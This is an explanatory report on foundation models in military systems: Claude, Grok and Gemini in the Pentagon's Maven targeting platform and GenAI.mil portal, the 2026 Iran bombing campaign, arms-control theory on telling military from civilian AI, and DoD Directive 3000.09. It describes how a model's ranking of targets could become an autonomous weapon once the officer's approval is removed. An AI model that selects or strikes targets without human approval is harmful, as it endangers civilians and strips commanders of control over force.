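# National and international rules for foundation models in military systems

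## What are foundation models, and how do armed forces use them?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many civilian or military tasks. Familiar examples are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The United States military has used Claude since 2024, including in a large bombing campaign against Iran in 2026. Olson (2026) points out in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that civilians ask the same model for marketing emails and recipes.

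National law and defence policy, companies' contracts to supply the models, treaty talks, and voluntary commitments by states and firms all bear on the military use of foundation models. In discussing military AI, diplomats have mostly focused on autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), governments have paid growing attention to other military uses of AI only since 2023. The best-documented military uses of foundation models are outside autonomous weapons.

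### How a general model becomes a military tool

Foundation models learn general patterns from their data, and customers then adapt them. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with older AI models that each did one job, such as recognizing images or predicting stock prices.

The first stage of building a foundation model is pre-training. For a language model, the developer runs an enormous body of text through a neural network, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. These adjustments lower the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). The text covers medicine, law and war, and the network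 cannot predict it well without capturing much of its content, even though the training procedure is not specific to any of those subjects. Pre-training produces a file of weights, and the developer learns much of what the model can do by testing it. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model.

Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset, at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. A customer can fine-tune the model again on data such as intelligence reports. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argued that neural networks fail on tasks outside their training data, and that AI companies were therefore already fine-tuning commercial models on military data. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified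 AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September 2026 US officials were describing early deployments of "military-tuned" models. The phrase could mean that engineers changed the models' weights, or only the instructions and software around them.

The last step is to put the model inside a larger system. A language model only turns an input into an output, so other programs have to fetch documents, compose the request and pass the answer to a screen or another machine. In a common arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation, the system looks up relevant material and adds it to the request so that the model can base its answer on it. The Pentagon praised this feature when it adopted Gemini, but according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some service members worried that the material came by default from stored Google search results and could contaminate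 the answers. If they are right, testing the model alone would not reveal the fault, because it lies outside the model.

### Four layers

A military system that uses a foundation model can be divided into four layers: the model, the software around it, the hardware connected to it, and the people and rules governing its use. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for intelligence and targeting data, has all four.

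Maven's software comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a description given in March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, finds the unit best placed to strike a given target, and proposes a course of action, including the munitions. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the AI chief as saying that by September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems. The foundation model is one component of this software, and Claude was added in late 2024. The military system around it also includes the satellites, drones and radars that collect data, the aircraft and missiles that carry out strikes, the officers who review proposed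 targets, and the law, orders and contract terms that bind them.

The layers can change separately. In February 2026 the Trump administration barred Claude from government use after a dispute over the limits Anthropic placed on it, but the Pentagon kept Maven and looked for other models. Stanley stated under oath in June that xAI's Grok was already running in Maven. According to The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines*, the same statement said Grok was one of four models supporting operations on Secret and Top Secret networks. Removing Claude took longer than the order allowed. The deadline was the end of August, and the department confirmed only in October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the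 BBC that such models are not "plug and play", according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*.

A restriction on one layer therefore does not necessarily apply to the next. For example, a supplier's conditions can stop applying when the military stops using that supplier's model, and the legal review of a new missile may not cover the software that suggested its target.

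### Office work, intelligence and planning

Armed forces also use foundation models for paperwork, the application furthest from the use of force. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff of more than three million access to commercial chatbots, starting with Gemini. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reports that in February 2026 the department announced ChatGPT for the portal and claimed that the portal had a million users. ChatGPT went live there only on 31 August, together with a government version of Grok, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). Announcements in this field come well before working software, so it is worth checking which of the two a news story reports.

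GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified information. Navy guidance forbids users from entering personally identifiable or health information, and Pentagon and OpenAI officials have said they do not intend to use the portal's models for combat. Staff use it to write memos, make slides and draft award citations. Officials have also spoken proudly of using it for reports to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. All of this is well attested because the department advertises it. The department reported 1.7 million users by the end of August and more than 2 million in a single week by late September, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. User counts are little evidence of whether the tool helped, and early reviews from service members were mixed.

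Intelligence analysis is harder to document because it happens on classified networks. The most detailed account comes from former officials, contractors and others who spoke to the BBC in October 2026. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, they said that analysts went through satellite photographs and drone footage in Maven, and that the data then went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible military targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. Most of these people are anonymous, but their account fits the Wall Street Journal's report in March that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments" among other things. There is less evidence about the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the military used Claude there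 through Palantir, but the model's task remains unclear.

The department told Congress in May 2026 that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil for planning. Nine writers used it to produce a complete operations order in six weeks, for an exercise set in Latin America and the Caribbean, the area of US Southern Command. The department said this usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months, according to Military Times. There is little reason to doubt that the corps wrote the order this way. The comparison is weaker evidence because the department was promoting its own platform, and the time saved doesn't show whether the order was any good. The corps used the same portal that other staff use to write memos.

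### Target recommendation: the Iran campaign

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in 38 days. News reports soon credited Claude with a central part in the bombing. The sources for these claims vary considerably in reliability.

Officials have confirmed Maven's role by name. Stanley described its use publicly and said in a sworn June statement that it had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). Claude was almost certainly used during the campaign too. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) paraphrases Stanley as referring to Anthropic products then in use in military operations in Iran,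 and two unnamed sources separately confirmed Claude's use in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

Accounts of what Claude did in Iran rely on unnamed sources. The Washington Post's sources, summarised in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), said that Maven with Claude had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post's questions. The reports do not establish how many of these suggestions became strikes, though readers sometimes confuse them with the 1,000 strikes of the first day. It is also unclear from the reports which tasks Claude performed and which Palantir's own software performed. The Guardian, as summarised in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, attributed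 the choice of weapons and an automated assessment of a strike's legal grounds to Palantir's system. Klare writes that commanders could have the combined system list targets by type and rank them, but the senior officers he quotes mentioned only Maven or "advanced AI tools", not Claude.

The evidence about Grok needs similar care. The headline that Grok took part in the 2,000 strikes combines two separate statements that Stanley made under oath, that Grok was in use in Maven by June and that Maven had enabled the strikes. He was also testifying in support of xAI, which was being sued over the gas turbines that power its data centre, so the government had a motive to stress how much the military needed the model.

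The most important case for judging these systems is still unresolved. On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Klare puts the dead at over 170, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The site had once belonged to a military base, and US intelligence maps did not yet show its conversion. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the school had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he calls AI's part in the strike unclear, and officials told the New York Times in March that human error was the likelier cause. O'Connor cites later media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. In all of these accounts, the map data was out of date and people failed to catch the error.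 As of 26 November 2026 the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry, which alone could show whether a language model made things worse.

### Lavender, Gospel and other narrow systems

Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza, are not foundation models but narrower programs that process surveillance data to produce targets, according to Khlaaf and colleagues, who severely criticize military use of both kinds of system. Discussions of AI targeting still often group the two with the use of Claude in Iran. Mishra and colleagues list them among the consequences of the transformer, the 2017 network design that made foundation models possible.

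A foundation model and a program built for targeting may produce similar output, and an officer who must check a recommended target faces much the same problem with either. But they are very different to regulate. A rule can name a program that an army commissions for targeting, and the program has no civilian customers, while a foundation model has millions and may have hostile users too. According to the September 2026 CBS News report *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked user had tried to use Claude against US naval forces.

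Maven contains both narrow AI and a language model. The original Project Maven of 2017 used computer vision, a narrow technique, to pick out objects in drone footage, and the language model was added in 2024. An official who says that "AI" found a target in Maven could mean either one.

### Decision support and control of weapons

The systems described so far are decision-support software, which analyses, recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a person approving that particular target. If an army wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar, decision-support software might match the radar's signal, put it third on a target list and suggest a missile. An officer then reads the entry and orders the strike. With an autonomous weapon, the officer instead launches a drone to search an area for radars of that type,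 and an hour later the drone finds one and dives into it.

States disagree about which weapons the term should cover. India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target by themselves, and worry that a broader definition would include guided missiles. Bruun and colleagues report that most other states think selecting a target already includes identifying it.

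None of these accounts of the Iran campaign describes a foundation model releasing or steering a weapon. That is weak evidence that none has done so anywhere, because much of this work is secret and the press focused on one platform. Both sides in the Anthropic dispute took the possibility seriously enough to fall out over it, since fully autonomous weapons were one of the two uses the company refused to allow. An autonomous weapon does not need a foundation model, and the drone in the example could use a simple signal detector. But a language model could be part of either system, and an engineer could move it from the first to the second by removing the officer's approval and connecting the model's output to the weapon, without changing the model's weights.

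## Why is military use hard to tell from civilian use?

A foundation model shows few outward signs of how people use it. The same weights can produce a recipe or a one-page report on a possible target, and both requests can run on the same kind of server. Limiting military use requires detecting it first, which outsiders mostly can't do.

Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. (This is separate from the legal duty to distinguish combatants from civilians.) In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) used the idea to explain why states have managed to limit some military technologies but failed to limit others. Almost every weapon is related to a civilian technology, so having civilian uses can't by itself explain the failures.

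### Detection and disclosure

States that sign an arms control agreement need enough information to catch cheating, but the inspectors who collect it may also learn where the other side is weak. *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper on the race to build superintelligent AI, summarizes earlier work by Vaynman and describes the ideal check as one that would show only whether a state complies. Real inspections reveal more than that, and how much more depends on the technology.

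Distinguishability determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes:

- Physical characteristics. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a freighter lacks, while the agents in biological weapons are microscopic and some have peaceful uses.
- Development. The military version may need its own equipment and production methods, or it may come off the same line as the civilian one.
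- Deployment. Armies put some technologies in places where no civilian would, such as missile silos.
- Speed of conversion. The longer it takes to turn a civilian product into a weapon, the more time rivals have to notice.

When a technology does badly on these criteria, a state can break a treaty without hiding the activity, so its treaty partners need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect the violation.

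How much that monitoring would expose depends on integration, which is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Vaynman and Volpe judge integration by the technology's range of uses and the cost of each further unit. In their example, inspectors checking a ban on armed drones would have to visit civilian drone factories, because a state could secretly build armed drones there. The inspectors would see the production base for all the country's other military drones, which an adversary could later bomb or sabotage. They might also see the design of a power system that a commercial competitor would like to copy. Inspectors at a uranium enrichment plant, by contrast, learn a lot about enrichment but very little about other military equipment, such as tanks.

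The two properties give four combinations.

| | Few, specialised uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects for agreement: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, combat aircraft |
| Hard to distinguish | Modest prospects: nuclear technology | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

States can still reach agreements in the mixed cases. Civilian nuclear technology is hard to tell from military, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but governments have accepted inspections because these reveal little about their other military forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that they feared losing any other secrets. States could limit warships without inspectors. The naval treaties of 1922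 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and left each power to watch the others' shipyards through its own intelligence services. Neither solution works in the dead zone, where an agreement would need intrusive inspections that would reveal too much.

### Rockets, satellites and the evidence for the theory

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms. They divided the 24 into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. For each episode, they coded both properties as high or low, recorded any attempt at an agreement, and judged whether the outcome and the negotiators' reasons fitted the theory. By their own coding, 23 episodes support the theory strongly, one supports it moderately, five are neutral, and none contradicts it.

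That score probably overstates the support for the theory. The same two people coded the technologies, the outcomes and the fit between them, and some of their judgements look generous. They count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone, although their summary lists no attempt at an agreement in that case. The lack of an agreement proves little if nobody wanted one, which is why they scored hypersonic vehicles as neutral.

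The better evidence comes from technologies that changed while the negotiating states stayed the same. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the nuclear missiles, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and took off from well-known sites, while the missiles sat in hardened silos. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). Other scholars credit better spy satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate in which analysts said the two kinds of rocket were easier to tell apart because the rockets and launch sites differed.

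Military and civilian uses of space technology became harder to tell apart over time. Early satellites did few jobs, and American intelligence could tell what most of them were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans insisted that it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could in principle settle such questions, but that the disclosures might create "an unacceptable risk".

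The most persuasive comparison is from June 1979. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the second SALT agreement, which covered missiles they could tell from space rockets, while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress. This was six months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the period of better relations, so the state of relations can't explain why one negotiation succeeded and the other didn't.

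One objection is that a government that dislikes a ban will always call it unverifiable. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from technical experts, and each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. He adds that the talks on checking the Biological Weapons Convention, another dead-zone case, failed partly because of ordinary disputes over export controls and commercial secrets. The obstacle the theory identifies is therefore real, but the theory can't show how large it was in a negotiation that one side may not have wanted to succeed.

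### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe end their article by placing AI in the dead zone. This is an extrapolation, because their dataset contains no AI. They explain in the online appendix that they left out technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and satellite navigation, along with components and means of production, such as semiconductors and high-performance computers. Most of these would have counted as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no agreement limits them, so including them would have made the theory look even stronger. Vaynman and Volpe thought this would be misleading, because states had little to gain from mutual restraint in such technologies anyway. They also describe AI as an enabling technology, so it belongs with the group they excluded.

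The appendix describes one attempt to police general-purpose equipment. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to make sure that about 7,000 German factories were not producing arms. They were told to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery built specially for war material, such as lathes for gun barrels. Many machines could do both jobs, and the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under the guise of railway work. The inspectors resorted to repeated surprise visits. Germany put up with these because it had lost the war, a condition that an agreement between the United States and China could not reproduce.

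Military and civilian foundation models are hard to tell apart on all four attributes of distinguishability. A file of weights has no shape or size that marks it as military. Pre-training is the same for either use. The Pentagon's staff and the public use versions of the same commercial products. Conversion can be as quick as typing a different request, although the months the Pentagon needed to replace Claude suggest that fitting a model into a classified system takes longer.

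Vaynman and Volpe expected the signs of military use to be hidden in an AI system's source code, so that inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Even that access would often fail to reveal military use of a foundation model, because the model's weights are the same for every customer unless someone has fine-tuned it for military work. The evidence is in the requests sent to the model, the documents that the surrounding software fetches, and the screens or machines that receive the answers. An army would be even less willing to show these to an inspector than the model's inner workings.

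The data centres that train models are easier to see, since they need thousands of chips, a great deal of power, and cooling. But Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run might ask for chip inventories and network traffic records, which could also show how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support national security work. States could instead rely on their intelligence services to find the military facilities. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says this is sufficient in many cases, but warns that some high-risk military uses may have no easily detected facility.

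*The Manhattan Trap* draws on Vaynman and Volpe to conclude that arms control "for AI in general" is unlikely to succeed, but an agreement could be narrower. Vaynman and Volpe themselves suggest that states manage behaviour instead of capabilities. Such a rule would govern what armies do, and other states would watch for the effects, so they could respond only after the damage. In a later chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. On this view, how easily the two can be told apart is partly a matter of choice, as it was with rockets once the superpowers moved their missiles into silos.

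### Hickey's four factors

Alan Hickey applied the theory to foundation models in *The GPT Dilemma* (July 2024), which he wrote while working at OpenAI, a company with a stake in how governments treat such models. He accepts that the models are highly integrated and that their military and civilian uses are generally hard to distinguish. He adds that this difficulty varies over a model's life, from the chips and data used to build it to the system in which a soldier uses it. He divides that life into four factors and rates the components of each, using his own judgement rather than measurements.

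| Factor | Component | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| Inputs | Computing power | Low to medium |
| Model capabilities | Generality | Falls as models generalise better |
| Model capabilities | Knowledge of particular domains | Falls as models improve in key domains |
| Model capabilities | Uncertainty about capabilities | Falls as uncertainty grows |
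| System use | Hardware | High |
| System use | Software | Medium |
| System use | Information environment | Medium |
| Deployment | Specialisation | Rises as military and civilian deployments diverge |
| Deployment | Spillover | Falls as more civilian gains carry over |

An inspector can learn little about a model's purpose from its pre-training data, because developers use the same broad material whatever the purpose. Fine-tuning data are more revealing. A collection of satellite images of missile launchers has a fairly clear use, but a state can convert a civilian model cheaply by fine-tuning it. Algorithms, under which Hickey includes the weights, are the hardest input to inspect, since developers keep the details secret and the files are small enough to move without easy detection. Computing power is somewhat easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Satellites and sensors might pick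 up the heat and power consumption of a large training run, and in 2024 only one company, ASML, could make the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. An observer could infer from this that a state was training a large model, but would still have to guess why.

A model's capabilities get harder to classify as military or civilian as they grow. Long-term planning is useful to both a general and a logistics company, and a model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence reports. Even narrow models can be hard to classify. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2023) describes a drug-discovery program that suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Developers often test civilian models openly, while armies test theirs covertly, so a rival may not know what the military version can do.

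Hickey's third factor, system use, covers everything around the model. Hickey gives software a medium rating because a chatbot for customers can become a tool for psychological operations, though companies can watch for abuse on their own platforms. The information environment, meaning the quality of what states can find out about each other, also gets a medium rating. Foundation models make false images and reports cheaper to produce, but they also help analysts sift satellite and sensor data. Hickey does not claim to know which effect will be stronger.

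Hardware is the only component he rates high. A missile system has a limited range and would cost a lot to repurpose. His example is the American Aegis system, which can intercept short- and medium-range missiles but does other jobs poorly. The United States could signal a narrow defensive aim by deploying it. A foundation model might learn to predict the path of a longer-range missile, but Aegis would need different hardware to hit one.

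This high rating is of limited help because it applies to weapons, while the best-documented military uses of foundation models are in office work, intelligence and planning, where the hardware is mostly servers and screens. An observer in Iran could easily identify an American missile, but could not tell from it whether Maven had proposed the target, let alone whether a language model had contributed. Hickey's most visible component is therefore missing or uninformative in the kind of use that has spread fastest.

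### Civilian or military before offensive or defensive

Scholars of international relations have more often asked whether a rival's weapons are offensive or defensive than whether a technology's use is military or civilian. The question comes from the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, and its neighbours arm in response because they can't be sure that protection is the aim. This is more likely to spiral into conflict when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

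Hickey argues that a state must establish that a rival's capability is military before it can decide whether the capability is a threat. Asking whether a capability is offensive or defensive also makes no sense early in a model's life. A warehouse of chips is neither, but one can ask whether the army or a bank is going to use it. He adds that the line between civilian and military, though blurred, is easier to observe than the line between offensive and defensive.

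The argument holds for chips, data and training, but it is less useful once an army has openly adopted a model. The Pentagon advertises its chatbot portal, so rivals already know the use is military, but this tells them little about whether it is dangerous. They would want to know whether officers are using the chatbot to draft award citations or to rank targets. Neither "military or civilian" nor "attack or defence" quite captures this difference, because both tasks are military and a target list can serve attack or defence.

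### Specialisation, spillover and the ratio y/x

Hickey's fourth factor, deployment, depends on specialisation and spillover. Specialisation is how far the military's models differ from those that civilians use. A drone has to navigate with a computer small and light enough to fly, and it can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so it tends to run a different model from an office assistant. Weight and delay matter much less for military planning or weapons research, and Hickey thought the difference might disappear there. Spillover is how far gains in civilian model capability become gains in military capability. It can be high even when specialisation is high. For example, an army might run a heavily modified model that still improves every time the civilian model it is based on does.

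Hickey expresses spillover as a ratio. If civilian capability rises by x percent and military capability rises by y percent as a result, the ratio, or conversion rate, is y/x. Suppose a new generation of models is 10% better at civilian work. If the army gets 2% better as a result, the ratio is 0.2, and a rival can treat most civilian progress as harmless. If the army gets 9% better, the ratio is 0.9, and civilian progress is nearly as worrying as military progress, even when everyone involved has peaceful intentions. Hickey reads a ratio close to 1 as a sign of low distinguishability.

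The percentages have no common unit. If a model's score on a civilian test rises from 90 correct answers in 100 to 95, the score has increased by 5.6% but the errors have fallen by 50%, so the civilian improvement, x, could be either 5.6 or 50. If military capability rises by 5%, the ratio of military to civilian improvement is 0.9 when x is based on the score and 0.1 when it is based on errors. The military percentage also depends on the measure chosen. An army could count the targets it processes in a day or the share it identifies correctly, and a faster system might improve the first figure while worsening the second.

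The ratio is also unlikely to stay constant. Hickey observes that many military tasks require more reliability than the models of 2024 had, so small civilian gains made little difference. Such gains could add almost nothing for years, then a great deal once a model became reliable enough to use. The ratio is useful for thinking about spillover, but it could not be written into a treaty.

In 2024 Hickey called it low, explaining that "the military integration of foundation models is very limited". That description was soon out of date, at least in the United States. Claude was added to Maven later that year, and by September 2026 more than two million people were using the Pentagon's chatbot portal.

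It is harder to say whether the ratio itself has risen, because wide adoption doesn't necessarily mean large spillover. One good model in a targeting system may add much more to military strength than two million people using models to write memos. Measuring the ratio would require replacing an older model with a newer one inside the same military system and comparing the results. The Pentagon did swap models in 2026, for political reasons, but the public accounts include no such comparison. The closest available figure is the time the Army reportedly saved on its operations order, which compares using a model with using none.

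Hickey's judgement was reasonable for its date, but it is probably too low now for intelligence and planning, where the military uses much the same models as civilians and can adopt better ones as they appear. There is far less evidence about drones and missiles. The Ploughshares Monitor reported in 2023 that experts disagreed about how easily armies could adapt civilian technology, and that disagreement still seems unresolved for weapons.

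### Three distinctions that rules may need

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "distinguishability" only for the question of whether a use is civilian or military. Rules for foundation models often also depend on whether a military use is permitted or prohibited, and on which version of the model is running. Applying the term to these two questions stretches its original meaning, but a rule can fail if any of the three questions can't be answered.

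A rule that lets civilian customers have a model but keeps it from an army must distinguish civilian from military use. Hickey says this distinction depends on who the user is. The user is easy to identify when the Pentagon openly uses a model, but hard to identify when a contractor serves both markets or an army rents time in a commercial data centre under another name.

To check compliance with a rule that allows some military uses and forbids others, an observer must be able to tell them apart. Arms control has faced this problem even with plainly military objects. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Vaynman and Volpe found a similar problem with combat aircraft and armoured vehicles.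 Tanks are easy to distinguish from civilian vehicles, but states still needed inspections to count them because they are mobile and fairly easy to hide. With foundation models, the forbidden use may differ from the allowed one by a single step. If a rule lets a model recommend targets but not attack without approval, an observer has to know whether an officer really reads each recommendation and can refuse it, because the missile, the servers and the weights are the same in both cases.

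The version of a model matters because a test or legal review covers only the version examined. An army might test a model in March, fine-tune it on new intelligence in May and receive an update from the supplier in June. Either change could alter how the model behaves, but the screen would look the same to the officer using it. Hickey warns that even inspectors standing next to a weapon would struggle to confirm that it runs a particular model, and that its owner could change the software after they left.

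How hard it is to tell whether a use is military, and which version of a model is involved, depends on who is looking. A reviewer inside a defence ministry already knows the use is military and can ask the engineers which version they installed. A rival government may have to work out both from satellite pictures and intercepted messages. A supplier can identify its own model, but once the model runs on a classified network, the supplier may know little about its use except that the customer is an army.

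## What do United States rules require?

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is an internal Pentagon order, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department first issued it in 2012, and the latest publicly known version dates from January 2023. It binds the department's own offices and forces, from the engineers who design a weapon to the commanders who use it. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) pointed out that the new version refined a review process but didn't ban building or deploying weapons that choose their own targets.

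### Who selects the target?

The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets by itself. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as one model of tank. A drone launched to look for and hit any radar of a certain type is therefore autonomous, because the officer who launched it did not select the particular radar it hits.

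A weapon can still count as semi-autonomous if its software finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, presents them to an operator, prioritizes the selected ones, times the shot and guides the missile. The operator only has to keep control over the decision about which targets to engage.

Designers of both kinds of system must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". It allows weapons that need no approval after activation, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack. A commander's judgement about where, when and against what to launch the weapon could be enough. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't use the phrase "in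 the loop".

The armed services must also test the weapon's hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Lawyers must review the weapon before the department buys or modifies it.

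The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or "systems that are not weapon systems". The first and last exclusions matter most for foundation models. The directive does not cover an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network, however little supervision the agent has, or software that only analyses intelligence or drafts plans.

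### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before operational use.

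In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and comes with a test plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second, they check the test results, the operators' training and the full legal review. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves, and that someone will monitor it for changes in its data and use.

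Four kinds of system are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

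The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the officials who conduct it asks. The waiver applies only to the senior review. The testing rules, the legal review requirement and the requirement to allow for human judgement are in other parts of the directive, which do not let the deputy secretary waive them. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the department to publish it.

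Outsiders have little evidence of how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had been through the review. When asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department had seen the 2012 review as a barrier to developing any autonomous systems, and the 2023 update was meant to correct that misunderstanding. The review may therefore have deterred some projects, or the exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted to build, but the public record doesn't show which.

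### One model, from ranking targets to releasing a munition

Suppose a language model reads sensor reports and ranks ten possible targets, and an officer picks one and orders an aircraft to strike it. If the model runs in separate planning software, as Claude did in Maven, the directive most likely doesn't apply, because the software is not a weapon system. A lawyer could argue that software tied closely enough to a missile is part of the weapon. The weapon would then be semi-autonomous, so the directive's rules on design and testing would apply, but it would not require senior review.

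Engineers then connect the model's output to a launcher and remove the need for the officer's approval. The model may still rank the ten targets in the same order, but the system now selects and attacks a target on its own, so it is an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review before formal development.

| What the model does | Likely status under the 2023 text | Design and testing rules | Senior review |
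|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks targets in separate planning software | Not a weapon system | No | No |
| Ranks targets within a weapon's own controls, and an officer selects each one | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| Fires at missiles approaching a base, under an operator who can stop it | Autonomous, supervised | Yes | No, exempt |
| Selects a target and releases a munition | Autonomous | Yes | Yes, unless waived |
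| Does the same after changes that take it beyond the earlier approval | Autonomous, modified | Yes | Yes, again |

The directive sets no minimum level of scrutiny for the officer's decision in the second row. An officer who accepts a hundred recommendations an hour and barely looks at them still formally selects the targets, even if this is not a real check. Public accounts of Maven in Iran describe systems in the first two rows. The most widely reported use of a foundation model in war therefore needed no senior review, and the directive may not have applied to it at all.

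Software in the first row must still be used lawfully and is subject to other internal guidance, including the doctrine on how American forces choose targets. The Pentagon revised that doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried a Bloomberg report, the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

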